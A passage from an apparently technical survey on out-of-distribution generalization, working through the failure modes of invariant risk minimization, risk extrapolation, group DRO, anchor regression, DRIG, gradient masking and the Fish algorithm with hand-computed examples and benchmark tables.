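training domains and they are diverse enough. For diversity, the theorem requires that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]x-\mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$, one for each domain, span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Roughly, each domain must add an equation that the earlier ones didn't already imply. Two random halves of one dataset give the same vector and count as a single domain. Exact coincidences of this kind are rare between domains that really differ, but near coincidences may be common.

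With 20 inputs and rank 10, the theorem requires 13 domains. The networks for Colored MNIST take 392 inputs, and a linear representation of rank 10 would need 422 domains. Yet IRM does well on Colored MNIST with only two. In the paper's synthetic regressions, with 20 inputs and three domains, it recovered the causal coefficients more accurately than pooling or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that in such problems only the causal representation can match the expected label across even two domains. They have no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models.

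### Fewer domains than spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* what happens when IRM has too few domains. In their model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and the hidden features are Gaussian with a mean that changes sign with the label. This mean and the variance are the same in every domain for the invariant features, but vary across domains for the $d_e$ spurious features. The classifier receives a one-to-one function of all these features, and the data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

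If that function is linear and there are more than $d_e$ training domains, every useful linear solution of the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ domains or fewer and linearly independent spurious means, some solution satisfies the constraint exactly, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimizes risk among the solutions that satisfy the constraint, so in this case its optimum relies on spurious features.

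A small case shows how. Take two training domains and two spurious features with variance 1. For the label $+1$, their means are $(2,1)$ in the first domain and $(1,3)$ in the second, and for $-1$ the signs reverse. The combination

$$s=0.4\,z_1+0.2\,z_2$$

has a mean of $+1$ or $-1$, matching the label, and a variance of 0.2 in both domains. The best classifier on $s$ is therefore the same in both, so the IRM constraint holds, and the risks are equal, so REx imposes no penalty either. The error rate is 1.3%. An invariant feature with the same means and a variance of 1 would have an error rate of 15.9%. In a target domain with means $(-2,-1)$, the rule based on $s$ is wrong 98.7% of the time.

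A third training domain with means $(-1,2)$ would expose the problem, because no combination of the two spurious features has the same relation to the label in all three domains. In general, each new domain can remove one such combination. Colored MNIST also fits this count, with one spurious feature and two training domains. A collection of photographs may have thousands of spurious features but come from only a few places, which would leave many combinations in place. But if real targets differ from the training domains in only a few directions, many of these combinations would do no harm, and the theorem's worst case would be too pessimistic.

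*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) adds a second condition to IRM, a limit on the amount of information in the representation. This helps when the invariant features already determine the label, because spurious features then add information without improving prediction, and the limit tends to exclude them. The limit gives no obvious protection in the example above, where $s$ is a single number that predicts the label better than the invariant feature, so a compact representation could easily keep it.

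### A network that is invariant only near the training data

The second result of Rosenfeld and colleagues concerns nonlinear models, and it is more troubling because adding a few domains doesn't solve the problem. They draw a ball around each training domain's spurious mean, and another around its mirror image for the opposite label, large enough to contain nearly all the training examples. They then construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the model behaves like one trained on the pooled data.

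If the spurious features have variance 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the squared radius, $\epsilon d_e$. With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon=2$, at most four examples in a million fall outside, and the model matches the best invariant predictor on the rest. The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, while the reduction in risk from using spurious features outside the balls is roughly proportional to $p$. For any fixed $\lambda$, a small enough $p$ can therefore make this model score better than a truly invariant one.

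The balls cover very little of a distant target domain. With five training domains, if the target's spurious mean is at least 44 units from each training mean and from each training mean's mirror image, the model classifies over 99.9% of target examples as pooled training would. For comparison, an example with 100 features typically lies about 10 units from its own mean. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, and pooled training relies on features that predict reasonably well in every training domain, the model's error rate on the target exceeds 97%.

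Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no fundamental advantage over pooling in this setting, and they extend the result to REx and similar objectives. The proof shows that such a model exists and has a nearly perfect score, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network seems unlikely to learn such a sharp switch at a boundary that hardly any examples cross. Still, a low penalty doesn't guarantee how a network will behave far from its training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, cite earlier work arguing that IRM can beat pooling only when the domains' inputs overlap considerably.

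### An example in which IRMv1 does worse than pooling

Kamath and colleagues found that IRM can fail even without distant targets or high dimensions. They reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, $X_1$ for the digit class and $X_2$ for the colour, each $+1$ or $-1$. The digit class differs from the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour differs from the label 20% of the time in the first training domain, 25% in the second and 90% in the target. Unlike in the original task, the digit is the better predictor even in training, so this version looks easier.

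The table gives half the mean squared error, with unlimited data, for pooled training, exact IRM (which allows any classifier on the representation) and the scalar version that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows. When $X_1=1$, pooled training outputs 0.94 if the colour agrees with the digit and 0.45 if it doesn't. Exact IRM outputs 0.8 in both cases. Scalar IRM outputs 0.96 and 0.29, so it depends on colour more than pooled training does.

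| Domain (how often colour disagrees) | Pooled | Exact IRM | Scalar IRM | Always output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain (20%) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Second training domain (25%) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Target (90%) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The algebra behind this, which Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied, takes only a few lines. Let the model output $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, and write $a$ and $b_e$ for the average products of the label with the digit and with the colour. Here $a=0.8$, and $b_e$ is 0.6 and 0.5 in training. The scalar condition in domain $e$ is

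$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2.$$

Subtracting the equation for one domain from that for the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which gives the zero predictor or the digit rule with $w_1=a$. The other is

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}},$$

which gives $w_1=0.625$ and $w_2=\pm0.331$. With the positive sign, this has the lowest training risk of the four solutions, so scalar IRM selects it. The solution doesn't depend on $b_e$, and further training domains leave it in place. It remains the choice as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them.

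To see why the scalar condition accepts this model, group the examples by the model's output and compute the average label in each group:

| Model output | Average label, first training domain | Second training domain | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The model is slightly overconfident when its output is high and underconfident when the output is low. Multiplying all its outputs by one number would fix one error and worsen the other, so the derivative is exactly zero in both domains. Exact IRM excludes the model because the average label for a given output differs between domains.

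The damage is limited to the model's confidence, since all three models choose the class that the digit indicates and so have a 10% error rate in every domain. The spurious solutions also require $a^2>1/2$, so the digit must disagree with the label less than 14.6% of the time (7.7% for log loss). In the standard Colored MNIST it disagrees 25% of the time, and IRMv1 finds the right answer there. Many real tasks probably have cleaner labels, so success on Colored MNIST may make IRMv1 look better than it is.

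Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on images, with 100 random settings for each method. On the standard version with squared loss, IRMv1 clearly beat pooling. On the version with 10% noise, the two did about equally well. The theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than pooling there, and the discrepancy presumably arose because training never reached the exact optimum. IRMv1 fell behind pooling more visibly in a network that processed colour and digit separately.

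This criticism has at least two replies. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) allows more general classifiers. Each training domain has its own classifier on a shared representation, and the model predicts with their average. The algorithm adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the risk in its own domain, and stops when changing any one classifier no longer lowers that risk. The paper proves that these stopping points correspond to invariant predictors, even with nonlinear classifiers. In the example, a classifier that could adjust each output separately would raise the output 0.29 to 0.38 in one domain and to 0.50 in the other, so the spurious solution would not be stable.

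The other reply is to add the V-REx penalty, as *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) does. The spurious solution has risks of 0.15 and 0.17 and the digit rule has 0.18 in both domains, so a strong enough variance penalty favours the digit rule. Because lowering risk conflicts with reducing the penalties, the paper treats them as separate objectives and looks for a Pareto-optimal compromise, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. However, adding the V-REx penalty again causes problems when noise differs between domains.

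### When exact IRM picks the wrong invariance

Solving the original two-level problem wouldn't remove every difficulty. Kamath and colleagues construct domains with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to $-1$, 0 or 1. In every domain, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given only $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given only $X_2$. Both rules are invariant, but no rule that uses both inputs is. A parameter $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ controls how often $X_2$ is 0, in which case the second rule can only predict 0.

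The first rule has a risk of 0.47 in every domain, and the second has $0.47+0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM correctly finds both rules and picks the second. In the worst targets that rule has a risk close to 0.50, the same as always predicting zero. The feature's usefulness varies across domains even though its relation to the label is stable. Requiring the joint distribution of features and labels to match across domains would exclude the second rule, but it would also exclude every useful rule whenever the frequency of the labels changes.

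Whether an invariance found in training extends to new domains depends on how the domains vary. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, domains lie along a continuous path where only the colour noise changes at first, and only the digit noise changes later. However many training domains come from the first part, the digit's relationship to the label looks fixed. For finite sets of inputs and labels, they prove that almost any two domains suffice for exact IRM if all the probabilities vary analytically, which rules out a path that suddenly changes direction.

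### Noise in small samples and memorization in large networks

The examples above assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, no useful predictor is likely to meet the exact constraint. Kamath and colleagues take three training domains in which the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time, then change the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes to colour. Scalar IRM then returns the zero predictor. IRMv1 gives almost the same model as before when $\lambda$ is small, but jumps to the zero predictor at a large value of $\lambda$. Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to degrade gradually when the data are only approximately invariant, but this seems to hold only at moderate $\lambda$. One remedy is to let the classifier's risk in each domain exceed the best possible risk by up to a small tolerance. Another is to raise $\lambda$ only slowly as the sample grows.

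Large networks have the opposite problem, since they can satisfy the penalty too easily. Yoshida and Slavakis prove a bound for any non-negative risk whose derivative with respect to $w$ changes at a rate of at most $L$: if the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, then in every training domain

$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\right|^2\le 2L\delta.$$

A network that memorizes its training labels has a small $\delta$ and therefore a small penalty, whatever features it uses. With labels of $\pm1$ and half the squared error as the loss, $L$ is about 1 for such a network. A total training risk of 0.001 then limits the penalty in each domain to 0.002, less than half the colour rule's penalty of 0.0049 in the earlier calculation. At that point the penalty hardly affects training, so IRMv1 is close to ordinary pooled training.

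*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) tries to reduce this overfitting by computing the penalty over a distribution of plausible classifiers, because a single classifier can fit the training set by luck. The distribution is wide when data are scarce, so a representation that memorizes the training data is less likely to appear invariant.

Yoshida and Slavakis instead extrapolate the penalty, to imitate domains more varied than the ones available. The extrapolation in REx relies on risk being an average over the distribution, and a squared average derivative isn't one. They therefore square the derivative for each example first and then average:

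$$J_e(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_e\left[\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\ell(w\cdot\Phi(x),y)\Big|_{w=1}\right|^2\right]$$

This is never smaller than the original penalty. Applying either the minimax REx or the V-REx formula to the values of $J_e$ gave the modest and mixed results on image datasets described earlier.

Changing the order of squaring and averaging brings back the noise variance that the two-batch estimate was meant to remove, so $J_e$ isn't zero for an invariant model when labels are noisy. In the example with 10% digit noise, $J_e$ is 0.23 in both training domains for the digit rule, but only 0.09 and 0.11 for the spurious solution. Comparing the penalties alone, the minimax form ranks the digit rule above the spurious solution only if it allows weights below about $-6.5$, and the V-REx form does so only if the variance coefficient is above about 3,000. Whether this matters in practice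 probably depends on how noisy the labels are.

### Testing whether a representation is invariant

A network can drive the IRM penalty to zero by memorizing the training data, so a low penalty on that data is poor evidence of invariance. It is better to compute the penalty on held-out examples from the training domains. A penalty near zero on the training data but much larger on the held-out examples indicates memorization.

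A low penalty on unseen examples still isn't enough, as the two-input example shows. A stricter test groups those examples by the model's output and compares the average label in each group across domains, as in the table above. The averages of 0.38 and 0.50 for the lower output reveal the dependence on colour. That difference would reach two standard errors with roughly 1,700 examples from each domain. The residual test from invariant causal prediction can serve the same purpose, and Peters and colleagues note that it extends to logistic regression. With too little data, either test may miss a real difference.

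IRM's constraint concerns all the features, and the output is only one summary of them. One can test the constraint by freezing the representation, refitting the classifier separately on part of each domain's unseen data, and measuring on the rest how much the risk falls compared with the shared classifier. The refitted classifier must be flexible enough to adjust different outputs differently. Reporting the risk itself also helps, because a constant representation can pass the test while being useless.

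Small violations of this requirement can matter a great deal. In the two-input example, even a perfect refit to each output lowers the training risks by only 0.001 and 0.007, yet the model's risk rises to 0.38 in the target. A better test, where possible, is to change the suspected shortcut directly, for instance by recolouring the digits and leaving everything else alone. If the outputs change, the model uses colour, whatever the penalty's value. This test only works for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

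None of these checks would expose Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction, which behaves invariantly on practically every example from the training domains. Detecting that kind of failure requires data from a domain unlike any of the training domains.

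## Which rule suits which shift, worked by hand

Colored MNIST is simple enough to compare the training objectives by arithmetic. Suppose there are two equally large training domains, and a model must follow either the digit rule or the colour rule. The digit rule is wrong 25% of the time in every domain. The colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in the first training domain, 10% in the second, and 90% in the target domain. The table gives the value of each objective for both rules, with the error rate as the risk. Each method selects the rule with the lower value.

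| Method | Colour rule | Digit rule | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.25 | Colour |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.25 | Colour |
| Minimax REx, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ | 0.30 | 0.25 | Digit |
| V-REx, $\beta=100$ | 0.55 | 0.50 | Digit |

For minimax REx, the colour rule's value is $0.20-0.10\,\lambda_{\min}$, which exceeds 0.25 when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. At −0.5, the perturbation set just reaches a domain where colour is wrong 25% of the time, as often as the digit is.

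For V-REx, the colour rule's risks add up to 0.30 and their variance is 0.0025. The digit rule's risks add up to 0.50 and don't vary. V-REx therefore selects the digit rule once $0.0025\,\beta$ exceeds 0.20, or $\beta$ exceeds 80. This threshold assumes summed risks and the population variance, which divides by the number of domains. Code that averages the risks would switch at 40, and code that also uses the sample variance would switch at 20. With log loss and the original formula, V-REx would switch at a $\beta$ of about 37 from a colour rule that gives its chosen label a probability of 85% to a digit rule that gives 75%. A value of $\beta$ from one paper may therefore be of little use in another paper's code.

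Weights of 8 and −7 on the two training domains reproduce the target's rate of colour-label agreement. They also reproduce its whole joint distribution, because the domains differ only in how often the colour contradicts the label. Every model's target risk is therefore

$$R_{\text{target}}=8R_1-7R_2.$$

This gives 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90% for the colour rule and 25% for the digit rule. Anyone who knew the weights could calculate the target risk without target data, but the estimate would be noisy. If each training risk has an independent standard error of 1 point, the calculated target risk has a standard error of almost 11 points.

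A real network can also combine the two features. Kamath and colleagues work out the best pooled model for squared loss, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. When the digit and the colour indicate the same label, the model outputs 0.89 times that label. When they disagree, it outputs 0.31 times the label indicated by the colour, so the digit changes the model's confidence but never its predicted class. On the target, half the model's mean squared error is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the best model that uses only the digit and 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero.

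The penalty strength matters more with so many possible combinations than in a choice between two rules. In a Colored MNIST experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a $\beta$ of 100 gave the lowest risk on the worse training domain, so group DRO would select that model. Stronger penalties raised the training risks but made performance more consistent across domains.

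### Why IRM needs the right loss

Under 0–1 loss, which counts only whether the chosen class is wrong, IRM selects colour. A classifier that receives only the colour can follow it, reverse it, or always give one of the two labels. The error rates are as follows:

| Classifier | First training domain | Second training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 20% | 10% |
| Reverse the colour | 80% | 90% |
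| Always give the same label | 50% | 50% |

Following the colour is best in both training domains, so a classifier on colour alone satisfies IRM's constraint. A classifier on the digit alone also satisfies it, but has higher total risk. The colour classifier would violate the constraint only if colour were wrong more than half the time in one training domain and less than half in the other.

Squared and log loss depend on a classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy, so the best classifier depends on the expected label. The label matches the colour with probability 80% in the first domain and 90% in the second, so no single classifier on colour is optimal in both. The label matches the digit with probability 75% in both domains, so the same digit classifier is optimal in both, and IRM selects it.

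The violation is small, though. Giving the colour's label a probability of 85% in both domains raises the log loss above its minimum by only 0.009 in the first domain and 0.011 in the second, while switching from colour to the digit raises the total log loss by 0.28. This helps explain why the practical version of IRM needs such a large penalty coefficient. Accuracy is also a poor check on invariance, because predicting the colour's label is the most accurate use of colour in both domains.

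### Unequal noise reverses the verdict

Now suppose the right predictor has an error rate of 10% in one training domain and 30% in the other, and the rates differ only because the annotators in the second domain made more mistakes. Guessing at random has a 50% error rate in both. Pooled training compares average error rates, which are 20% for the right predictor and 50% for guessing. Group DRO compares the worst error rates, which are 30% and 50%. Both methods therefore select the right predictor.

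For V-REx, the right predictor's value is $0.40+0.01\,\beta$ and the value for guessing is 1.00, so V-REx selects guessing once $\beta$ exceeds 60. The colour problem requires a $\beta$ above 80, so no single $\beta$ works for both problems. Minimax REx selects guessing only when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −1, so any value between −1 and −0.5 works for both. This range exists because the gap between the risks is twice as wide here as in the colour problem, and Minimax REx penalizes the gap itself while V-REx penalizes its square. With other error rates the range could easily disappear.

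IRM tolerates unequal noise in regression but not with a yes-or-no label, because more labelling mistakes change the expected label. Here the feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other, so the best classifier under log loss differs between them. If this is the only feature, exact IRM can only make a constant prediction, which is no better than guessing. Under 0–1 loss, IRM would correctly keep this feature, but it would also keep colour in the earlier problem.

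Subtracting the lowest achievable error in each domain, as minimax regret does, fixes the noisy-label problem but does harm in the colour problem. With noisy labels, the right predictor then has an adjusted risk of zero in both domains. In the colour problem, colour is the best predictor in both training domains, so its adjusted risks are also zero, while the digit's are 5% and 15%. V-REx would then select colour for every $\beta$. The correct baseline is the error of the invariant predictor, but that predictor is what the method is supposed to find.

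The two problems can't be distinguished by error rates, because the better-performing predictor has unequal risks in both cases. Carefully relabelling a sample from the harder domain would help, because the right predictor's errors would fall if annotation mistakes had caused them.

### Shifts in the inputs alone

Under pure covariate shift, IRM has no unstable feature to remove, so with a flexible enough model it learns the same predictor as pooled training. Group DRO and REx can still help a model that is too simple to fit every input.

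For example, suppose the input is 1 or 2 and the label is its square. The model can only multiply the input by a number $b$. The input is 2 in 10% of cases in one training domain, 30% in the other and 90% in the target domain. The table gives the squared errors.

| Method | $b$ | Error at input 1 | Error at input 2 | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.50 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.925 |
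| Group DRO | 1.63 | 0.399 | 0.543 | 0.529 |
| REx with equal risks | 1.67 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

Group DRO and REx fit the rarer input better but have a larger error on the common one. If the target consisted entirely of 1s, pooled training would be best, with a risk of 0.250. A model that could learn the square would have no error on either input, so the choice of rule wouldn't matter.

IRM can even do harm if the classifier is as limited as the model. The best multiplier is 1.31 in the first training domain and 1.63 in the second, so the only solution they share is to multiply by zero. The relation between input and label does not change across domains here, but the poor fit makes it look unstable.

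### Anchor regression

In these examples, group DRO protects too little against the reversed colour, while a strong REx penalty can discard a useful predictor. Anchor regression offers an adjustable compromise for linear models. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from an "anchor" $A$, a variable that influences the system but that nothing in the system influences. It can be the domain label. Let $r_b=Y-b^\top X$ be the residual, with $X$ and $Y$ shifted to have mean zero over all the data. For a domain label, the method solves

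$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r_b-\mathbb{E}[r_b\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r_b\mid A])^2\big].$$

The first term measures how much the residuals vary within domains, and the second measures how far each domain's average residual is from zero. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary pooled regression. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the variation that the anchor causes. Under that method's assumptions, the limit is the causal coefficient. To compute the solution, we multiply each domain's averages of $X$ and $Y$ by $\sqrt\gamma$, leave the deviations from those averages unchanged, and fit one ordinary regression.

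One of the paper's examples has two equally common domains, $A=-1$ and $A=+1$, and a hidden variable $H$ that affects both the input and the label:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The variances of $H$ and the noise terms are all 1. The causal coefficient is 1, but $X$ also carries information about $H$, so a larger coefficient predicts better in training. Minimizing the objective gives

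$$b=\frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma}.$$

On the target, a fixed shift $t$ replaces $A$, and the mean squared error is $(3-b)^2+(1+t^2)(1-b)^2+1$.

| Method | $b$ | Error, $t=0$ | Error, $t=1.8$ | Error, $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression, $\gamma=1$ | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient, $\gamma\to\infty$ | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

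The causal coefficient has the same error under every shift, but it is the best of the three only under the largest one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals the worst-case error over all shifts up to a strength set by $\gamma$. In this example, those are the shifts with $t^2\le\gamma$, so a $\gamma$ of 5 covers shifts up to 2.24, compared with 1 in training. This makes $\gamma$ easier to interpret than $\beta$, because $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is the ratio of the largest expected shift to the shifts in training.

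The guarantee covers only the directions in which the anchor moves the data, but it still holds when the anchor directly affects the label or the hidden variable, which would invalidate the usual instrumental-variable estimate. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the shift acts on the hidden variable, and the causal coefficient does worse than both pooled and anchor regression at every strength of shift. The method also doesn't need as many domains as inputs. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) notes that the anchor estimate is still well defined with fewer anchors than the causal coefficients would require. The theory above is linear, although *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) mentions an extension to nonlinear regression.

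### DRIG

Anchor regression responds only to differences in domain averages. Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), from Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, also uses differences in variance. Its objective is

$$\min_b\;\Big[R_{\min}(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R_e(b)-R_{\min}(b)\big)\Big],$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest risk among the training domains and the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. Setting $\gamma=0$ trains only on the easiest domain, and $\gamma=1$ gives pooled regression. A very large $\gamma$ recovers the causal coefficients if the domains differ through enough changes to the inputs and none to the label or hidden variables.

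In one of the paper's examples, the causal coefficient is 2 and the noise in the input has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in the label. The second training domain adds an independent random shift to the input, with a mean square of 1.25. With equal weights, the solution is

$$b=2+\frac{0.5}{1+0.625\,\gamma}.$$

The coefficient falls from 2.5 at $\gamma=0$ to 2.31 for pooled regression and 2.12 at $\gamma=5$. If the random shift had the same mean square but an average of zero, DRIG's solution would not change, while anchor regression would give 2.31 for every $\gamma$. If the domains differ only by fixed shifts, the two methods give the same solution.

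With two equally weighted domains and $\gamma\ge1$, DRIG and minimax REx have the same objective when $\lambda_{\min}=1-\gamma/2$. On the error rates above, DRIG would select the digit rule when $\gamma$ exceeds 3, but in the noisy-label problem it would select guessing when $\gamma$ exceeds 4. At $\gamma=16$ its weights for the colour rule are 8 and −7, the combination that gives the target. With more domains the methods differ, because DRIG can give a negative weight only to the easiest domain, whereas minimax REx can give one to every domain except the worst.

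DRIG's theory assumes a linear causal model and, in its main version, a reference domain that varies less than the others in every direction. Shen and colleagues say that without target data, the user has to choose $\gamma$ from knowledge of the subject.

### Two easy mistakes

Group DRO does not by itself find invariant relations. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some nonnegative weighted average of the training risks. In the colour problem, every such average gives colour an error between 10% and 20%, below the digit's 25%, so group DRO selects colour. It would select the digit if a third training domain had a colour error of 30%, because colour's worst error would then exceed the digit's. Pooled training on three equal domains would still select colour, with an average error of 20%.

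V-REx is an alternative to minimax REx. Both penalize differences between the same training risks, so using them together would penalize those differences twice.

### Shifts and rules compared

The table applies to models trained without target data. In linear problems, anchor regression and DRIG belong in the REx column, with a smaller $\gamma$ for milder shifts.

| Shift or difference between domains | Pooled training | Group DRO | REx | IRM |
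|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target mixes the training domains in new proportions | Good near the training proportions | Protects the worst mixture | Often too cautious | May discard useful features |
| A shortcut varies in training and reverses on the target | Fails if the shortcut predicts better on average | Fails unless the shortcut already does badly in a training domain | Works with a strong enough penalty | Can work with squared or log loss |
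| A shortcut is equally reliable in all training domains but fails on the target | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Only the inputs change, and the model can fit them all | Sufficient | Little to gain | Little to gain | Nothing to remove |
| Only the inputs change, and the model is too simple | Neglects rare inputs | Can help | Can help | No gain, possible harm |
| A numerical label is noisier in some domains | Works, but less precisely than noise weighting | Gives the noisy domain too much weight | Can discard the right predictor | Works if the noise has mean zero |
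| A yes-or-no label has more errors in some domains | Usually keeps the right predictor | Gives the noisy domain too much weight | Can prefer guessing | Can fail with squared or log loss |

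## Combining gradients, features or weights instead of losses

The rules so far compare domains by their losses or, in IRMv1, by how each loss changes when all the model's outputs are scaled by the same factor. Training also produces more detailed signals. Each domain provides a gradient, with one component for every weight in the network, and a distribution of internal features. If each domain or training run has its own model, the models' weights can also be combined.

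### Keeping the gradient components that agree

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) describes two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with arrows showing the answers and the other with handwritten solutions. A reader can solve every puzzle in both by learning to read the arrows and the notes, but the puzzles in a third book require learning chess. Averaging gradients over the two books allows a model to learn these shortcuts, because each one lowers the average loss even though it works in only one book.

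Their AND-mask averages the domain gradients as usual, then sets to zero every component whose sign differs between domains. If the gradients are $(0.5,-0.2)$ and $(0.3,0.4)$, their average is $(0.4,0.1)$ and the masked gradient is $(0.4,0)$. The second weight stays where it is, because a change that helps one domain would hurt the other. With $m$ domains, a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 sets how much agreement the mask requires. It keeps component $j$ only if

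$$\Big|\sum_{e=1}^{m}\mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big|\ge\tau m,$$

where $g_{e,j}$ is that component of domain $e$'s gradient. Setting $\tau=0$ gives ordinary averaging, and $\tau=1$ requires unanimity. With ten domains and $\tau=0.8$, at least nine must agree.

The mask filters little when there are few domains. If the gradient signs were random, requiring unanimity would still keep half of the components with two domains, but only one in 512 with ten. In theory the mask adds almost no computation, but common software sums the gradients of all examples in a batch, so the training code has to compute each domain's gradient separately.

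Parascandolo and colleagues tested the mask on artificial data in which some inputs form interlocking spirals that separate the classes in every domain. Other inputs can be separated by an easy straight boundary, but that boundary differs between domains, and these inputs are random in the test data. The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. Standard regularizers, IRM and a method that aligns features all failed.

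They also trained a network to imitate an expert player of CoinRun, using 64 levels for training and 2,000 for testing. The mask lowered the test loss, but the comparison uses the lowest test losses among 1,024 trials per method, which probably makes both methods look better than they are. The experiment did not test the effect of the coin's position, so it provides little evidence about goal misgeneralization.

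The AND-mask doesn't remove a shortcut that helps in every domain, even if it helps more in some than in others. In the earlier Colored MNIST calculation with squared loss, the best pooled model has a weight of 0.29 on the digit and 0.60 on the colour. Training with the AND-mask from zero weights, in small steps, stops at about 0.30 and 0.51. Gradient steps in both domains increase the colour weight until it reaches the best value for the domain where colour is less reliable. By then, the model follows the colour whenever the two features conflict.

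Training can also get stuck in "dead zones", where the domains' gradients conflict on so many components that the model's weights barely change. *SAND-mask* (2021) replaces the all-or-nothing decision with a scaling factor that depends on how similar the gradients are in size as well as sign. This makes a lower threshold safer, but SAND-mask did slightly worse than the original mask on a standard benchmark.

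### Rewarding gradients that point the same way

A small step of size $\alpha$ against domain 1's gradient $G_1$ changes domain 2's loss by about $-\alpha\,G_1\cdot G_2$. If the inner product is positive, learning from one domain also helps the other. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, add the average inner product over all pairs of domains to the training objective:

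$$\frac1m\sum_e R_e(\theta)\;-\;\gamma\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}G_i\cdot G_j$$

The inner product of the two gradients above is $0.15-0.08=0.07$, which is positive despite the conflict in the second component. The objective steers training towards weights where the gradients agree more, without blocking any component. When a model is at the lowest possible loss in every domain, all the gradients are zero and the reward is too, so a model with higher training loss can score better on the objective.

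Optimizing this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Shi and colleagues avoid them with an algorithm called Fish:

1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Take one ordinary gradient step on the copy for each domain in turn, in random order.
3. Move the original weights part of the way towards the copy.

The order matters because the second gradient comes from weights that the first step has already moved. Let $H_e$ be the matrix of second derivatives of domain $e$'s loss. After a step on domain 1, domain 2's gradient is approximately $G_2-\alpha H_2G_1$. Averaged over both orders, the copy's total movement is

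$$-\alpha(G_1+G_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,(H_2G_1+H_1G_2).$$

The last bracket is the gradient of $G_1\cdot G_2$, so the steps increase the inner product without requiring a second derivative. In a small experiment, Fish was about ten times faster than optimizing the objective directly. Its drawback is that $\gamma$ is no longer a setting. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) points out that MLDG, an earlier method that repeatedly splits the training domains into two sets, maximizes essentially the same inner product.

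Shi and colleagues first tested Fish on pictures of squares and ovals. Each training domain had its own two colours, one for each shape, but colour did not predict shape in the test pictures. With ten domains, Fish exceeded 90% test accuracy while pooled training was still at chance. Pooled training needed at least 40 domains to reach 95%, presumably because memorizing 80 colours is harder than learning the shapes.

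Their main experiment used six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. They also produced the pooled results themselves, using the same networks.

| Dataset and measure | Pooled training | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellite images (correlation) | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Camelyon17, tumours at an unseen hospital (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| FMoW, land use from satellite images (worst-region accuracy) | 30.9% | 34.6% |
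| CivilComments, toxic comments (worst-group accuracy) | 58.1% | 72.8% |
| iWildCam, animals at unseen cameras (F1 score) | 25.1 | 22.0 |
| Amazon, ratings from unseen reviewers (10th-percentile accuracy) | 53.3% | 53.3% |

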